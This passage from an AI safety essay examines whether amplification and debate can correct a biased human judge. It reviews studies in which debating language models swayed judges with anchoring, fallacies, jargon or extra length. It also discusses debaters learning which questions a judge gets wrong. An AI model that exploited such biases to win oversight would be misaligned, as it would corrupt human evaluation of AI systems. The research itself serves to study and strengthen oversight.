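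Designers could use such chains to measure people's priors without asking for plausibility ratings. Yeung and Griffiths (2015) did this for beliefs about causes in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, and obtained priors quite different from those researchers had proposed. But *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, shows that if learners have different priors, those with the strongest biases disproportionately influence the chain, so a prior measured this way might not represent the average judge.

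Chains can also exaggerate a prior if learners always pick the most probable hypothesis. When each learner sees only one day of data, even a late bus raises the newcomer's second hypothesis to only 43%, so such a learner would never pick it. A designer who trains each round on the model's single most probable answer risks the same exaggeration.

When amplification is repeated, each round might replace some of what the model learned from statistics and careful decomposition with the tendencies of the judges and the network. More data per round slows this loss. If each learner in the bus example passes on thirty days of data instead of three, the fifth learner still picks the true hypothesis 88% of the time. Fresh evidence from the world also helps, as Navarro and colleagues note, because the chain then no longer depends only on its own output.

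*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested two small language models over ten rounds of training on generated text. A measure of how systematically sentence structure matched meaning rose until the third round and then fell well below its peak. Keeping only the 70% of the text that scored best on comprehension tasks each round prevented the decline, while keeping a random 70% didn't. For amplification, this suggests checking each round's answers against an outside standard, such as questions with known answers, before training on them.

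The analogy with iterated learning fails in one important respect, because a shared error can keep growing as amplification moves on to longer texts. If judges overrate each link by 0.05 nats and the texts double in length each round, the undeserved gain rises from 3.2 nats at 64 claims to 6.4 at 128 and 12.8 at 256. In iterated learning, a chain of Bayesian learners keeps answering the same question, so its drift stops at the prior.

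## What debate can correct when the judge is biased

In a debate over Prior(Z), one AI system wins by persuading the judge that the other has the probability wrong, so training rewards it for finding whatever the judge has overlooked. In amplification, nobody has a particular reason to look for the judge's mistakes.

### A debate over one prior

Take the earlier example of a new theory about diet that describes a plausible biological mechanism. Its probability should be 2.0%, but a reader who gives the base rate too little weight says 17%. A debate might run like this:

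1. Alice, one of the AI systems, proposes 17%, which matches the judge's first impression.
2. Bob, the other system, objects that 17% is too high because new theories about diet rarely hold up.
3. Alice can concede or dispute the comparison. For example, Alice might argue that this theory belongs with theories based on large trials, which succeed more often.
4. The judge decides that narrower point. If Bob wins it, Bob sets out the rest as counts. Of 10,000 new theories, 100 are true, and 80 of those describe a mechanism. So do 3,960 of the 9,900 false ones. That makes 80 out of 4,040, or 2.0%.
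5. The winner receives a reward, and the learned prior trains on the judge's final figure.

Bob could equally have attacked a figure for being too low. Alice therefore does best by proposing whatever the judge would settle on after hearing the objections. Debate also saves the judge's attention, since Bob can pick out one unsupported sentence among hundreds and ask for the evidence.

### Showing the judge an error

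All this depends on the judge recognising an error once a debater points it out. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, acknowledged that it relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

A violation of a probability rule meets this condition. If a judge makes the same conjunction error as the forecasters in Istanbul, Bob only has to show the judge the two estimates together. The judge can check the argument, much as students could when a partner explained the Linda problem. But the argument doesn't settle which estimate to change, so the debaters then have to argue about that without a proof.

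A story that merely sounds right is harder to attack. Suppose the judge overrates the chance that moving a bus depot makes drivers start in heavy traffic. If Bob says that the link only sounds right, and Alice answers that it sounds right because it is true, the judge has nothing to check. Bob would do better to find records of other depot moves, or to tell an equally good story in which the drivers avoid the traffic. Pennington and Hastie's mock jurors convicted at similar rates when both sides told a story and when neither did, so the effects of two good stories may roughly cancel out. But a rival story helps only if the true account makes as good a story as the false one.

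### Debaters who play on a bias

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater tries to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Each of 369 people read one debate between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had most often suspected. In most of the debates, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length.

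These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), a gain of about 0.35 nats from an even split. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but any one of them could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six language models, so a device chosen at random might have a smaller effect. A debater trained against human judges might move verdicts further.

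Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a device. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the device may have weakened its effect on them, or they may have named that side because they already distrusted it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the stories themselves may explain the difference. Overall, judges were right only about half the time. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the contrast between the broken rule and the good story, because a judge can check physical evidence more easily than a suspect's motive.

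### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges will often have opinions about Z's subject before a debate begins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy, which was a conversation with one copy that argued for the right answer about half the time.

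Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about 7 points in each group. With consultancy, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. But the comparison depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the detailed results, judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, an adviser who was right more than 70% of the time would do as well as debate.

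Debate corrected confident judges less often than hesitant ones:

| Judge's confidence in the first answer | Wrong at first, right after the debate | Right at first, wrong after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33.3% | 13.1% |

At these rates, if a shared bias leaves 90% of judges confident and wrong at the start, 39% would be right after the debate, so a majority vote would still pick the wrong answer. For the vote to pick the right answer, at least 31% of judges would have to start out right. Debate could therefore correct the result when the judges who start out right are a minority of at least that size, who would lose a vote held without debate. The calculation is probably optimistic for errors that nearly everyone makes, since people may be harder to persuade about those.

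*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference. Some of the gain from debate might come from judges merely doubting their first answers, because guessing alone would have raised accuracy to 50%.

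Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If corrections don't carry over to related claims, a judge who learns from Bob to distrust one passage of Z may still accept another that contains the same mistake.

Letting judges confer after a debate had mixed effects. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Replacing people with language models didn't reliably improve judging. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance.

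### Checking a model that is usually right

A judge may also start out trusting whatever produced Z. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied it in people checking an AI system's answers.

Recchia and colleagues first reanalysed an encouraging 2022 result, in which people who conversed with a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer contained 4.5 human messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. The researchers suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Harder questions might also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. If the researchers' explanation is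 right, the advantage of working with a model will shrink as models come to know everything their judges know.

In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. A language model's own answers were right on three of the four. Everyone could question a model before giving a final answer, and half of them first read arguments a model had written for both sides.

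| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accept the model's answer every time | 75% |
| Question a model | 69% |
| Read arguments for both answers, then question a model | 73% |

The arguments reduced deference to the model but didn't clearly improve overall accuracy. Readers moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 nats in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for people who didn't read them. Readers were also more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when a check matters, though this finding was exploratory.

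Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed a contradiction in the model's responses, used those responses to work out the answer, or both. If the model had been wrong but consistent, people would have had less evidence of its error.

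The main experiment allowed much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so the lists didn't help. Experts later examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the items on them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

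In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as support. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Neither experiment tested a full debate, but they suggest that judges shouldn't have to find the problems with Z themselves after seeing only a favourable account of it. Designers could show judges the case against Z from the start and ask for a first judgment before revealing how highly the search rates it.

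### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

In 2025, Irving, by then at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), analysed how a debate might tolerate a judge who makes mistakes. Irving treats the human judge as a source of answers for a larger procedure. The procedure can correct for random errors by asking a question repeatedly and averaging the answers, but if the judge is systematically wrong about a question, it has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

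Removing even random error can take a very large number of answers from the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates a protocol in which the judge's answers settle one disputed probability. The number of answers required depends on how sensitive the final result is to small changes in the judge's answers. It is about 20 million when a change in the answers' probabilities can shift the result's probability by at most the same amount. Proofs of this kind usually overestimate the number needed, but designers might need a model of the judge to supply so many answers, and the model would copy the judge's shared biases.

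For systematic error, Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also rewrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of the total. If Alice can still win, the conclusion doesn't depend on which questions the judge gets wrong. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when some argument for the statement survives that many wrong answers.

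Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite ten answers. If Alice's conclusion depends on all of its 20 steps being right, Bob can win by rewriting one. If it depends only on a majority of 25 separate observations, and all 25 favour Alice, Bob would have to rewrite 13, which is more than he is allowed.

Unfortunately, the prior of a long Z is fragile, like the twenty steps. Z is a conjunction, so Bob can push its prior as low as he likes by rewriting one answer to say that a claim is nearly impossible. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This removes errors that depend on the wording or the person, but not shared biases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a protocol that can handle more fragile arguments but needs more computation.

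Many of the biases that matter for a learned prior don't fit the assumption. A judge who slightly overrates every link in a good story is wrong about every link, so ε would be 100%. Designers could count only larger errors as wrong, but then the small ones would go unchallenged and add up over a long text.

### Which questions reach the judge

The fraction ε also depends on how the questions are chosen. Suppose a judge is wrong about one in a thousand of the questions people normally ask. Debaters trained to win may learn which questions those are. If half the questions they put to the judge come from that group, the judge is wrong about half the time, even though the original figure was accurate.

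Designers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, so they could define ε over those instead. They would still have to assume something about how often the judge is wrong on those questions, which may be strange ones that nobody has tested people on. This may get harder as debaters become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

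In practice, Bob also can't list every question to reject. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Designers reset Cliff after every answer and test it on sample questions to make sure it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to work out a good strategy before the debate begins, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, asked how anyone could measure ε. Many of the questions that designers would want people to answer have no source of correct answers to check against. Irving replied that people sometimes give more accurate answers when they have more time, expertise and colleagues, so comparing quick answers with careful ones gives some information about ε. He also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lowering it a little, though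 he admitted that this "isn't amazing".

The comparison with careful answers would miss any error that the careful judges share. Tversky and Kahneman's internists, for example, made the conjunction error about symptoms despite their expertise. The second option sets ε by how much caution designers can accept, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has the same problem. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and those rates have to be supplied for each application.

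Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's rewriting. In Dai's example, a perfect judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Bob could reject every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Alice would then have to prove her case without the judge's help. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, but a debate about one theory of diet looks similar, since questions about that theory are a tiny fraction of all the questions people could be asked.

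### Evidence with a common flaw

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving co-wrote, points out that pieces of evidence often depend on the same assumptions, and that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine them. This problem remains even if the judge answers every small question correctly. The paper is mainly about assessing whether a new AI system is safe, but it notes that Christiano's *Learning the prior* had already discussed the problem.

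Suppose ten studies all favour a theory about diet. A sound study favours the theory 80% of the time if the theory is true and 40% of the time if it is false. All ten studies used the same questionnaire, and there is a 10% chance that the questionnaire has a flaw that produces a favourable result whether or not the theory is true.

| How the judge combines the ten studies | How much they multiply the odds of the theory |
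|---|---|
| Ignores the possible flaw | 1,024 |
| Allows for the flaw in each study separately, then multiplies | 324 |
| Allows for one flaw common to all ten | 2.0 |

In the second row, the judge evaluates each study correctly, but the combined result is still 5.1 nats too high. Ten favourable results are barely better evidence than one, because a flawed questionnaire would also produce all ten.

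Debate can help here if Bob notices the questionnaire and tells the judge. The judge must then estimate how likely the flaw is. An estimate of 10% means the studies multiply the odds by 2.0, while 1% means they multiply them by 11.5, a difference of 1.8 nats. Some dependencies are harder to point out because a group of studies can be related even when no two of them are, just as the claims about coin tosses conflict only as a full set of ten.

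The chain rule would combine the evidence exactly, but only if the judge could keep every earlier piece in mind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests drawing up networks that record which pieces depend on which, and testing AI systems on sets of related events with known outcomes. It also proposes having an AI system replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and designers would score the first system by the accuracy of the predictions. People would then have fewer pieces of correlated evidence to combine, but they would still have to judge how the new studies depend on one another.
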